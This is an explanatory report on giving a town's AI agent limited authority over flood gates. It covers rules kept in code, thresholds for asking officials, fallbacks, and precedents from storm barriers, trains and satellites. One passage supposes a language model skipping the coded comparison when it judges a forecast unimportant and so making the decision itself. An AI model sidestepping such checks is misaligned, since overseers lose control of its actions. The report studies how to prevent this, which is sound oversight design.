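Code helps most when the model doesn't reason, and only slightly when a strong model does. For Gemini 3.5 Flash, code would have led to worse results, because the model chose better actions than its stated probabilities implied. The comparison probably overstates the benefit of code a little, since the researchers averaged five stated probabilities for each case and a busy agent might ask for only one.

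Small regrets in a test can still be expensive in service. If the town's agent departs from its rule at random 12% of the time, about as often as GPT-5.5 without reasoning, its saving over 1,000 wet-season days falls from about 5.5 million to 2.7 million, mostly because it closes the gates needlessly on more than 100 extra days. The real loss would probably be smaller, since GPT-5.5's errors tended to come in close calls, but applying the rule in code would avoid the loss entirely at almost no cost.

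Wang and colleagues tested the same idea on their exam questions by applying the correct threshold to each model's stated confidence. At penalties of 10 or more, this improved the average score of all ten models. Gemini 3 Flash, for example, rose from −0.517 to −0.169. But every model still scored below zero, the score for skipping every question. The stated confidence was far too high, so applying the correct threshold still led to too many answers.

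The town can avoid that problem for the gates too, because the calibrated flood forecast already gives the probability. The process could then have five steps.

1. The language model finds the latest forecast and gauge readings, looks for problems such as a reported motor fault, and fills in a fixed record with the event, place, time, probability and source.
2. Code compares the record with the original forecast file and stops if a value is missing, impossible or out of date.
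3. Code reads *C*, *L* and *R* from the town's settings and calculates the threshold.
4. Code compares the probability with the threshold and sends the command, or refers the case to a person if the town's rules require it.
5. The language model writes an explanation for the log but can't change the decision.

When no forecast gives the probability, the model has to estimate it from written reports. The town should then keep the costs out of the model's prompt, because the small models' probabilities changed when costs were included. It should also let the model reason before filling in the record. Aggarwal trained a small model to decline unanswerable questions, but it did so reliably only when the answer format allowed reasoning. In one run where the format did not, a related version made a prediction on all 48 unanswerable questions.

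It seems reasonable to pass a single stated probability to the code. For the best models that Smolin and Wilder tested, that number predicted the model's other answers more than 90% as well as all the remaining answers did together. It still varies from run to run. In two weaker models, about half of the variation in the probability for a given case depended on which line of reasoning the model followed. Averaging several independent estimates would reduce this variation.

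Estimates from a language model also need checking against outcomes. In the triage study, most models ranked patients well but stated poorly calibrated probabilities. Yamin and colleagues suggest choosing the threshold that gives the lowest loss on a sample of locally reviewed cases, then applying it outside the model. This works only while the estimates relate to outcomes in the same way, so the town should choose the threshold again whenever the supplier changes the model.

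When the rule is in code, the action can't contradict the recorded probability, and the wording of the costs can't move the threshold. A missing cost stops the process instead of going unnoticed, and the code uses the ratio the council chose. But the code will also act on bad inputs. It will close the wrong gates if the model records the forecast for another river, and it will use last year's damage figures if nobody has updated them. Checking the source and time of each value catches some of these errors, but not a wrong reading from a faulty gauge.

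Code also ignores anything the record has no field for. If a language model reads that a street market is blocking the gate, for example, the record needs a field for that information so that the code can stop and alert a person. The code should also run at every forecast update, whether or not the model has found anything to report. If it ran only when the model called it, a model that judged the forecast unimportant would skip the comparison and so make the decision itself.

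## Deciding what the agent may do without asking a person

With its rule in ordinary code, the town's agent can decide when to close the flood gates. The council still has to choose whether the code may send the command itself or must wait for an official to agree. Operators of storm barriers, railways and satellites have already faced this choice. (All the town's figures in this section are illustrative.)

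### The Maeslant storm barrier

The Maeslant barrier protects the Rotterdam area from storm surges with two 210 m wide gates that float across a shipping channel and sink to the bottom. According to the page *Maeslant Barrier* by Rijkswaterstaat, the Dutch agency that runs the barrier, it closes automatically when the predicted water level exceeds 3 m above the national reference level near Rotterdam, or 2.9 m near Dordrecht. Nobody has to approve the closure, but a team watches it and can take over.

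The barrier first closed by itself at its normal closing level on 21 December 2023, after 26 years in service. *Digitale innovatie in de waterbouw* (Bakker, Ponsioen and Jonkman) reports that earlier closures were tests or decisions by the manager. *Stormvloed tijdens storm Pia van 21 en 22 december 2023* (Zijderveld, Netel and colleagues, 2024) gives the sequence of events.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
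| About 01:00 | The computer pages the operating team |
| About 03:00 | The team is complete; the computer expects to close the barrier at 20:10 |
| 12:10 | The port receives a first warning |
| 16:30 | The port receives a request to stop shipping within two hours |
| 18:30 | The shipping signals turn red |
| 20:10 | The gates float out |
| About 21:30 | Both gates rest on the bottom |
| About 05:00 | Ships can use the channel again |

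The team's job was to step in if the computer failed or seemed about to make a wrong decision, and neither happened. Long before that night, forecasters had used a 50-run ensemble to put staff on standby. The team can also enter any level on a Rijkswaterstaat web page and see the ensemble's probability of exceeding it. People use these probabilities to prepare, but a single predicted level triggers the closure.

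The government chose that level with shipping in mind. According to the official gazette, Staatscourant (1997), the designers had assumed closure at 3.2 m, at most about once in ten years. A lower level was technically possible, but ministers also wanted to limit disruption to the port, so the computer applies a compromise that people made in advance.

One successful closure is weak evidence of reliability. Dutch law allows the Maeslant barrier to fail at most once in every 100 times it needs to close, according to Rijkswaterstaat's *Evaluatie Voorliggende Keringen* (2026). The government had earlier required no more than one failure in 1,000. It would take about 300 closures without a failure to show from experience alone, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below 1 in 100. Rijkswaterstaat therefore calculates the risk with a model and uses the results to decide what to test and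 repair. It also closes the barrier once a year as a test. One test stopped shipping for more than 15 hours, according to WOS's *Maeslantkering sluit zaterdag en legt scheepvaart tijdelijk stil*.

Automation also needs upkeep. EenVandaag's *Onderhoud stormvloedkeringen loopt achter en dat leidt tot zorgen* (2026) reports that Rijkswaterstaat has rated the condition of the country's storm barriers "moderate" for the first time. According to Rijkswaterstaat's *Marktconsultatiedocument* (2025), the agency plans to replace Maeslant's control system before 2030, when it will reach the end of its technical life and no longer meet the reliability requirements.

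### Venice's MOSE barrier

Officials decide when to raise MOSE, the 78 gates that can close off Venice's lagoon from the sea. On 8 December 2020, two months after the barrier came into use, they left it down and the city flooded. At the time, they raised the gates when the forecast tide reached 130 cm, and bulletins had predicted up to 120 cm, as MercoPress (2020) reports. The water reached 137 cm, according to CGTN's *Venice under water as complex dam system fails to activate* (2020), though the mayor put it at 145 cm.

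Venice's MOSE flood gates can rise within 30 minutes, but the activation procedure required 48 hours' notice. When officials realised that the forecast was too low, it was too late to raise the barrier (ANSA, *MOSE raised after miscalculation led to Venice floods*, 2020). They raised it the next day and met to review the procedure.

The day before, Comune di Venezia's *Convocazione del tavolo tecnico per le previsioni di marea a Venezia* (2020) predicted a tide of 120–130 cm but warned that uncertainty was high and the water could exceed 130 cm. A rule that uses only the best estimate leaves out that uncertainty. Suppose the best estimate was 125 cm and forecast errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 cm (an illustrative figure). The chance of exceeding 130 cm was then 31%, but a person or computer following the rule would still have mistakenly left the barrier down. Waiting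 for the best estimate to reach 130 cm means acting only when the chance of exceeding that level is at least 50%.

According to ANSA, officials later decided to raise the barrier at a forecast of 120 cm from the following autumn, and at 110 cm within two years. With the same assumed errors, the chance of a tide above 130 cm is 16% when the forecast is 120 cm and 2% when it is 110 cm. Raising the barrier at these forecasts also protects low-lying places such as St Mark's Square, which floods at about 100 cm.

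Lower triggers mean more closures. Venice raised its MOSE flood barrier 27 times in 2025 and a record 38 times in the 2025–26 season, according to Distretto Veneziano Ricerca's *Febbraio 2026* (2026). Adriaports puts the cost at around €200,000 a day and reports that the closures forced the port to reschedule 15% of inbound ships. The University of Padua's *Si può proteggere Venezia e preservare la sua laguna* (2026) describes a simulation of all 69 closures from 2020 to 2023, in which they cut sediment build-up on the salt marshes by 32%.

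About 30% of those closures were avoidable, but the researchers calculated that figure from observed tides, while officials had only forecasts. A false alarm ratio of 30% would be low for an agent whose protection costs little compared with the loss it prevents, so the result isn't evidence that officials closed the barrier too readily. It does suggest that they should consider harm to the marshes when deciding whether to close it. The closures also lasted more than twice as long as necessary on average, and better short-range forecasts could help shorten them.

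### Trains that brake and satellites that dodge

Japan's bullet trains brake automatically once an earthquake has begun, when there is no time to ask a person. Seismographs detect the first, weaker waves and trigger emergency braking before the strong shaking reaches the trains. In the March 2011 earthquake, the brakes came on about 10 seconds before the tremors arrived, and trains travelling at 270 km/h had slowed to about 100 km/h before the strongest shaking, according to the Government of Japan (2013).

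Braking a train early in an earthquake reduces the danger but doesn't remove it. *Earthquake Early Warning and Derailment of Shinkansen Train* (2005) reports that a train derailed in 2004 even though the alarm came one second after detection. In 2022, 16 of a train's 17 cars derailed despite automatic braking, according to The Nation's *Tohoku Shinkansen possibly derailed by quake’s 2nd jolt*.

People have a larger role in restarting the trains. After severe shaking, staff must inspect the line on foot or with inspection vehicles before service resumes, according to the operator, JR East. After weaker shaking, what trains may do depends partly on how strong the measured shaking was. JR East's *Shinkansen Early Earthquake Detection System Improvements* (2005) gives the limits as under 9 cm per second for normal service, 9 to 18 for running slowly, and 18 or more for staying stopped. The company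 had previously used ground acceleration, and expected the change to cut speed restrictions by about 30%.

Satellite operators also act on a calculated probability. In September 2019, the European Space Agency moved its Aeolus satellite because the chance of a collision with a SpaceX satellite had risen to about 1 in 1,000, ten times the agency's threshold. The two operators had discussed the risk when it was lower, but SpaceX said a fault in its paging system kept its staff from seeing later messages about the increase. The agency could still protect its satellite because its plan didn't depend on an answer.

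SpaceX's Starlink satellites now move by themselves to avoid collisions. The company has told the US Federal Communications Commission that they move when the chance of a collision is 1 in 100,000, a tenth of the usual industry threshold, and that they made nearly 50,000 manoeuvres in the six months to May 2024. That is about 270 a day, too many for people to review each one carefully. Each manoeuvre uses little fuel, so the low threshold can be worthwhile even if most manoeuvres are unnecessary.

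These systems can do only a few things, and each acts on a number that someone can check afterwards. The better ones also have a fallback that staff have practised. Venice had the machinery in 2020, but its procedure did not allow for a late change in the forecast. The record better supports giving the town's agent control of its gates than giving a language model general authority over an emergency.

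### When asking a person is worth the cost

Closing the town's gates costs 20,000, and a flood costs 400,000 if they are open. Suppose asking an official costs 2,000 in staff time. If the official somehow knew whether the flood would come, the town would pay 2,000 to ask and 20,000 for a closure only when necessary. With a flood probability *p*, the average cost is

2,000 + 20,000*p*.

Without asking, the agent takes the course with the lower expected cost, which is 400,000*p* when *p* is below 5% and 20,000 when it is above. Asking is therefore worthwhile when *p* is between about 0.5% (2,000/380,000) and 90% (18,000/20,000). It saves the most at 5%, where the agent's two options have the same expected cost.

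Nobody has such a reviewer. A real official might look at a river camera or phone someone upstream, then say whether to expect a flood. The table shows how much the accuracy of that answer matters.

| Reviewer | Expects a flood before real floods | Expects a flood on dry days | Worth asking between | Saving at 15% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knows the outcome | 100% | 0% | 0.5% and 90% | 15,000 |
| Has good extra information | 90% | 20% | 1.7% and 26% | 5,900 |
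| Has weak extra information | 80% | 40% | 3.2% and 11% | −2,000 |
| Sees only the same forecast | – | – | Never | −2,000 |

When the chance of a flood is 15%, the weak reviewer's answer contains some information but can't change the decision, so the town wastes the 2,000 it pays for it. Even if the reviewer expects a dry day, the chance of a flood falls only to 5.6%, and the agent should still close the gates.

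Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?*, apply the same principle to software agents that rely on stored information. In their example, an agent can send printed documents to a delivery address saved 60 days ago without checking it, but should confirm the address before sending something valuable. They also show that when an imperfect check costs money and a mistake would be bad enough, the agent should decline without checking, because even a reassuring result would leave too much risk. In one set of simulated tasks, their method cut the cost of checking by about a third compared with a fixed policy, but it let the agent proceed in only 44% of cases.

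A reviewer who knows no more about the weather can also help by revising the costs. Suppose an ambulance must use the road behind the gates on Thursday, which raises the cost of closing them from 20,000 to 80,000. The threshold for closing them rises to 20%, so the gates should stay open at 15%. Setting that cost is a judgment about priorities that the council may want a person to make.

People can also catch faults. At about 5:30 a.m. on 2 November 2023, Dutch water-authority staff noticed that the North Sea Canal had risen 30 cm in three hours, according to Waterschap Amstel, Gooi en Vecht's *Evaluatie hoogwater 2 november 2023*. A sluice at IJmuiden had stuck open and was letting in the tide, which a weather forecast alone would have given staff no reason to suspect. Rijkswaterstaat's *Evaluatie incident spuikokers Spui- en Gemaalcomplex IJmuiden 2 november 2023* reports that the authorities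 and a contractor followed agreed procedures and kept the water in Amsterdam from reaching a problematic height.

Asking an official to look for faults every day would be wasteful. If a fault makes a 15% chance look like 1%, leaving the gates open costs 40,000 more on average than closing them. A review costing 2,000 that always caught such faults would pay for itself only if they affected more than 5% of the cases reviewed. Automatic checks are better suited to quiet days, with an official called when a check fails.

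### Giving each action its own rule

The gates are a good candidate for automatic control because the town can reopen them, a needless closure does limited harm, and the code can check whether they have closed. An evacuation is a poor candidate because it can kill people and the agent can't undo the journeys. A message falls between the two because the agent can correct it but can't restore the time people have lost or be sure everyone sees the correction.

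| Action | Can the town undo it? | Harm if unnecessary | Time needed | Who should decide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move emergency vehicles | Yes | Small cost | A few hours | Agent |
| Close the gates | Usually | Blocked road and lost trade | Two hours | Agent, with an official able to stop it |
| Tell residents to move cars | Only partly | Lost time and perhaps weaker response later | A few hours | Agent, within limits set by officials |
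| Evacuate the district | No | Possible deaths and large costs | A full day, plus time to decide | Mayor |

A lack of time doesn't by itself justify letting the agent act without asking. If a flash flood leaves ten minutes to evacuate, an agent that orders everyone to leave may trap them on the road. The council should prepare a safer action for short notice, such as telling people to go upstairs, and decide in advance whether the agent may send that instruction without asking a person.

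For the gates, the town can use separate thresholds for asking and acting. If its duty officer has the good extra information in the table, the agent should leave the gates open below 1.7%, ask the officer between 1.7% and 26%, and close the gates without asking above 26%. Asking can be right even below the 5% action threshold because the officer may know of a danger that the forecast missed.

If, as assumed earlier, the forecast gives 10% on 40 of 1,000 wet-season days and 60% on 20, the agent would ask 40 times and close the gates without asking 20 times. Asking would save the town about 340,000 compared with closing the gates on all 60 days. That saving depends on the officer being as accurate on the fortieth question as on the first, and people who receive many false alarms may stop checking carefully. The town should track how accurate the officer's answers are and have the agent stop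 asking if they no longer reduce the town's costs.

### When nobody answers or the data stop

Waiting indefinitely for permission has the same effect as deciding not to act. Suppose the official who knows the outcome fails to answer 20% of the time. At a 15% flood probability, the average cost is 8,400 if the agent closes the gates when it gets no answer, and 16,400 if it leaves them open. For an action that the agent may take alone, the best fallback is whatever it would choose if there were no official to ask. When the official doesn't answer, the agent therefore closes the gates if the flood probability is at least 5% and leaves them open otherwise.

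This fallback shouldn't apply to an evacuation. If the mayor doesn't answer, the agent still lacks the mayor's authority, so it should call a named deputy while there is still time to act. The town should rehearse these calls on the phones people would use in an emergency, including a test in which the first person doesn't answer.

Missing data can itself be a warning. Suppose the forecast feed fails on 1% of dry days and 10% of flood days, because storms damage power and communications. With a base rate of 2%, the chance of a flood when the feed fails is

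(0.02 × 0.10)/(0.02 × 0.10 + 0.98 × 0.01) ≈ 17%.

The agent should then close the gates. Even if failures were only three times as common on flood days as on dry days, the chance of a flood would be about 5.8%, still above the threshold. If failures were equally common on both, the chance would be 2%, and the gates should stay open. The town needs records of past failures to tell how much more common they are on flood days, if at all.

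A river gauge can provide a second trigger when the forecast is missing. If the river rises by at most 30 cm an hour and the gates take two hours to close, they must start closing while the water is still at least 60 cm below the street. Adding an hour's margin raises the trigger distance to 90 cm. The gauge and the gates should have their own power supply, or one power cut could disable both.

The agent should check an implausible forecast before rejecting it, because an unprecedented flood can look like a mistake. It should first check the source file, the units and the river's name, then compare the forecast with a second one and with the gauge. Suppose the forecast gives a 100% chance of a flood, and the checks can't settle whether it is genuine before the gates must close. Closing them is then cheaper on average if there is more than a 5% chance that the forecast is genuine. If a forecast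 is implausibly low, the agent should use the last valid one for a limited time and call an official, rather than assume that there is no danger.

A barrier that fails to reopen can trap river water behind it. During the December 2023 storm, river water began to build up behind the closed Maeslant barrier at about 2 a.m. while the sea was falling. Dutch law sets no limit on the chance that such barriers fail to open, and Rijkswaterstaat recommends measurable requirements where the risk matters. The town should test opening as well as closing, and keep a way to move the gates by hand.

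### Who may issue public warnings

The town needs to name the person who can authorise a public warning, because an agent with access to a messaging system could otherwise end up issuing warnings without anyone having decided that it should. Naming a deputy also helps avoid the kind of dispute over responsibility that followed the Valencia floods.

The World Meteorological Organization wants national weather and water services to remain "the authoritative source of early warnings" (*Fostering global cooperation on AI for early warning systems*, 2026). This policy position doesn't settle who has legal authority in a particular country. *UAE Deploys First AI Agents for Weather Forecasting* (MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East) reports that specialists at the United Arab Emirates' weather service already approve everything its agents publish, and that the service also plans to require full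 traceability of the agents' processes and decisions as their work expands.

The town can follow the WMO's position without having a person review every text message. The national service issues the flood warning, and the town adds local instructions, such as which street to clear and by when. Officials can approve in advance the wording and the conditions for sending it. If the town's calibrated forecast conflicts with the national warning, the agent should call the duty officer instead of publishing a competing warning.

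The EU's AI Act may apply differently to the agent's two parts. The Act treats certain safety components in road traffic and water supply as high-risk. Once its duties for high-risk systems apply, people must be able to oversee those systems and stop them. The Act's definition of AI excludes software that only carries out rules written by people, as the European Commission explained in guidelines published in February 2025, so the town's gate code would probably not be covered. The language model that gathers the code's inputs could be subject to the high-risk duties if regulators counted it as a safety component.

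Reliability rules matter whichever software the town uses. According to Rijkswaterstaat, the Netherlands is tightening its requirement for the Hollandsche IJssel barrier from at most one failure to close in 200 demands to one in 1,500, and eventually one in 2,000. A council could set a similar limit for its gates, which should cover the whole chain from forecast to motor, because a gate with a reliable motor still fails to close if the command never reaches it.

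### Responsibility after the 2011 Queensland floods

The litigation over Wivenhoe Dam, upstream of Brisbane, shows how hard it can be to judge a decision based on uncertain forecasts. In January 2011, engineers had to decide how much water to release as heavy rain filled the reservoir. Releasing water early would flood bridges downstream and might prove unnecessary. Waiting would leave less room for later rain and could force much larger releases into a river that was already flooding.

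Thousands of flood victims sued the dam's owner, Seqwater, along with another state-owned water company, SunWater, and the State of Queensland. They argued that the engineers should have used rain forecasts to make room in the dam earlier. The engineers had relied heavily on rain that had already fallen.

In November 2019, the Supreme Court of New South Wales found for the victims. The trial judge held that the dam's operating manual required the engineers to take forecast rain into account, that they hadn't followed it, and that they had handled the releases negligently. SunWater and the state later agreed to pay A$440 million to settle the claims against them, while Seqwater appealed.

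The New South Wales Court of Appeal unanimously reversed the finding against Seqwater in September 2021. It held that the victims hadn't proved that Seqwater fell below the standard of care set by Queensland's Civil Liability Act. The appeal depended on that standard, not on which releases would have done the least damage, so the judgment doesn't establish that operators may ignore rain forecasts. A court elsewhere might also apply a different test.

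The appeal judgment came more than ten years after the flood, partly because people disagreed about how the operators should have used the forecasts. A town can reduce such disagreement by writing down which forecast the agent must use, how the agent turns it into an action and who may override the agent. An instruction to "consider the forecast" would leave these points unsettled.

When an agent acts without asking, the council is still responsible for the threshold, the engineers for the damage estimates and equipment, and the duty officer for any override. The supplier may share responsibility for a fault, depending on the contract and local law. All of them need a record of the information the agent had at the time, because a decision that looks wrong after a flood may have been reasonable when the forecast chance of flooding was 3%.

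### A specification for the town's agent

The council can describe the agent's authority on one page. The thresholds below are based on the costs and risks used throughout the example, so another town would have to calculate its own.

| Action | Probability | Who decides | If nobody answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move emergency vehicles | Severe flood, above 1% | Agent tells the duty crew | Call the reserve crew |
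| Close the gates | Flood, above 26% | Agent | No answer needed |
| Ask about closing the gates | Flood, 1.7% to 26% | Duty officer | Close above 5%; otherwise leave open |
| Keep the gates closed | Flood, above 1.25% | Agent | No answer needed |
| Tell residents to move cars | Flood, above 2.5% | Agent, using approved wording | No answer needed |
| Move patients upstairs | Deep flood, above 2.5% | Care-home manager | Call the deputy, then emergency services |
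| Evacuate other residents | Deep flood, above 1.8% | Mayor | Call the deputy mayor, then the regional emergency officer |

The 2.5% threshold for car messages allows for people becoming slightly less likely to respond after each false alarm. All probabilities must be calibrated and refer to the place and period that the action concerns.

Timing:

1. Ask the duty officer about the gates six hours before the expected flood and allow two hours for an answer.
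2. Start closing the gates no later than three hours before the expected flood.
3. Send an evacuation recommendation at least 27 hours before the road floods, which leaves three hours for the mayor and 24 for the evacuation. Call the deputy after one hour without an answer.

Checks before any action:

1. Confirm the river, place, period, units and issue time against the original forecast file.
2. Reject a missing or impossible value, and call the duty officer about an implausible one.
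3. Compare the forecast with the river gauge and a second forecast.
4. Check that no person, vehicle or market stall is in the way of the gates. If something is, stop and call the crew.

Fallbacks:

1. If the forecast feed fails, use the last valid forecast for up to six hours. After that, close the gates unless the duty officer confirms that they can stay open.
2. Whatever the forecast, start closing the gates if the river comes within 90 cm of the street and is rising.
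3. If the motors fail, send the crew to close the gates by hand.
4. Before reopening the gates, have the crew inspect the road and confirm that the river is below street level.
5. Let the duty officer stop any automatic action from the control room or at the gates, and require a reason afterwards.

Records:

1. Save every forecast, including those that led to no action, with the calibrated probability, the threshold, *C*, *L*, *R* and the software version.
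2. Log each question, answer, override and message, with the time and the name of the person responsible.
3. Record the river level outside the gates. A dry street after a closure may mean that the gates worked, and the town shouldn't count it as a false alarm.
4. Test the gates, backup power and call list before each wet season, including one exercise in which the duty officer doesn't answer.
5. Require the council's approval to change a threshold or give the agent a new action, and back-test the change before it takes effect.
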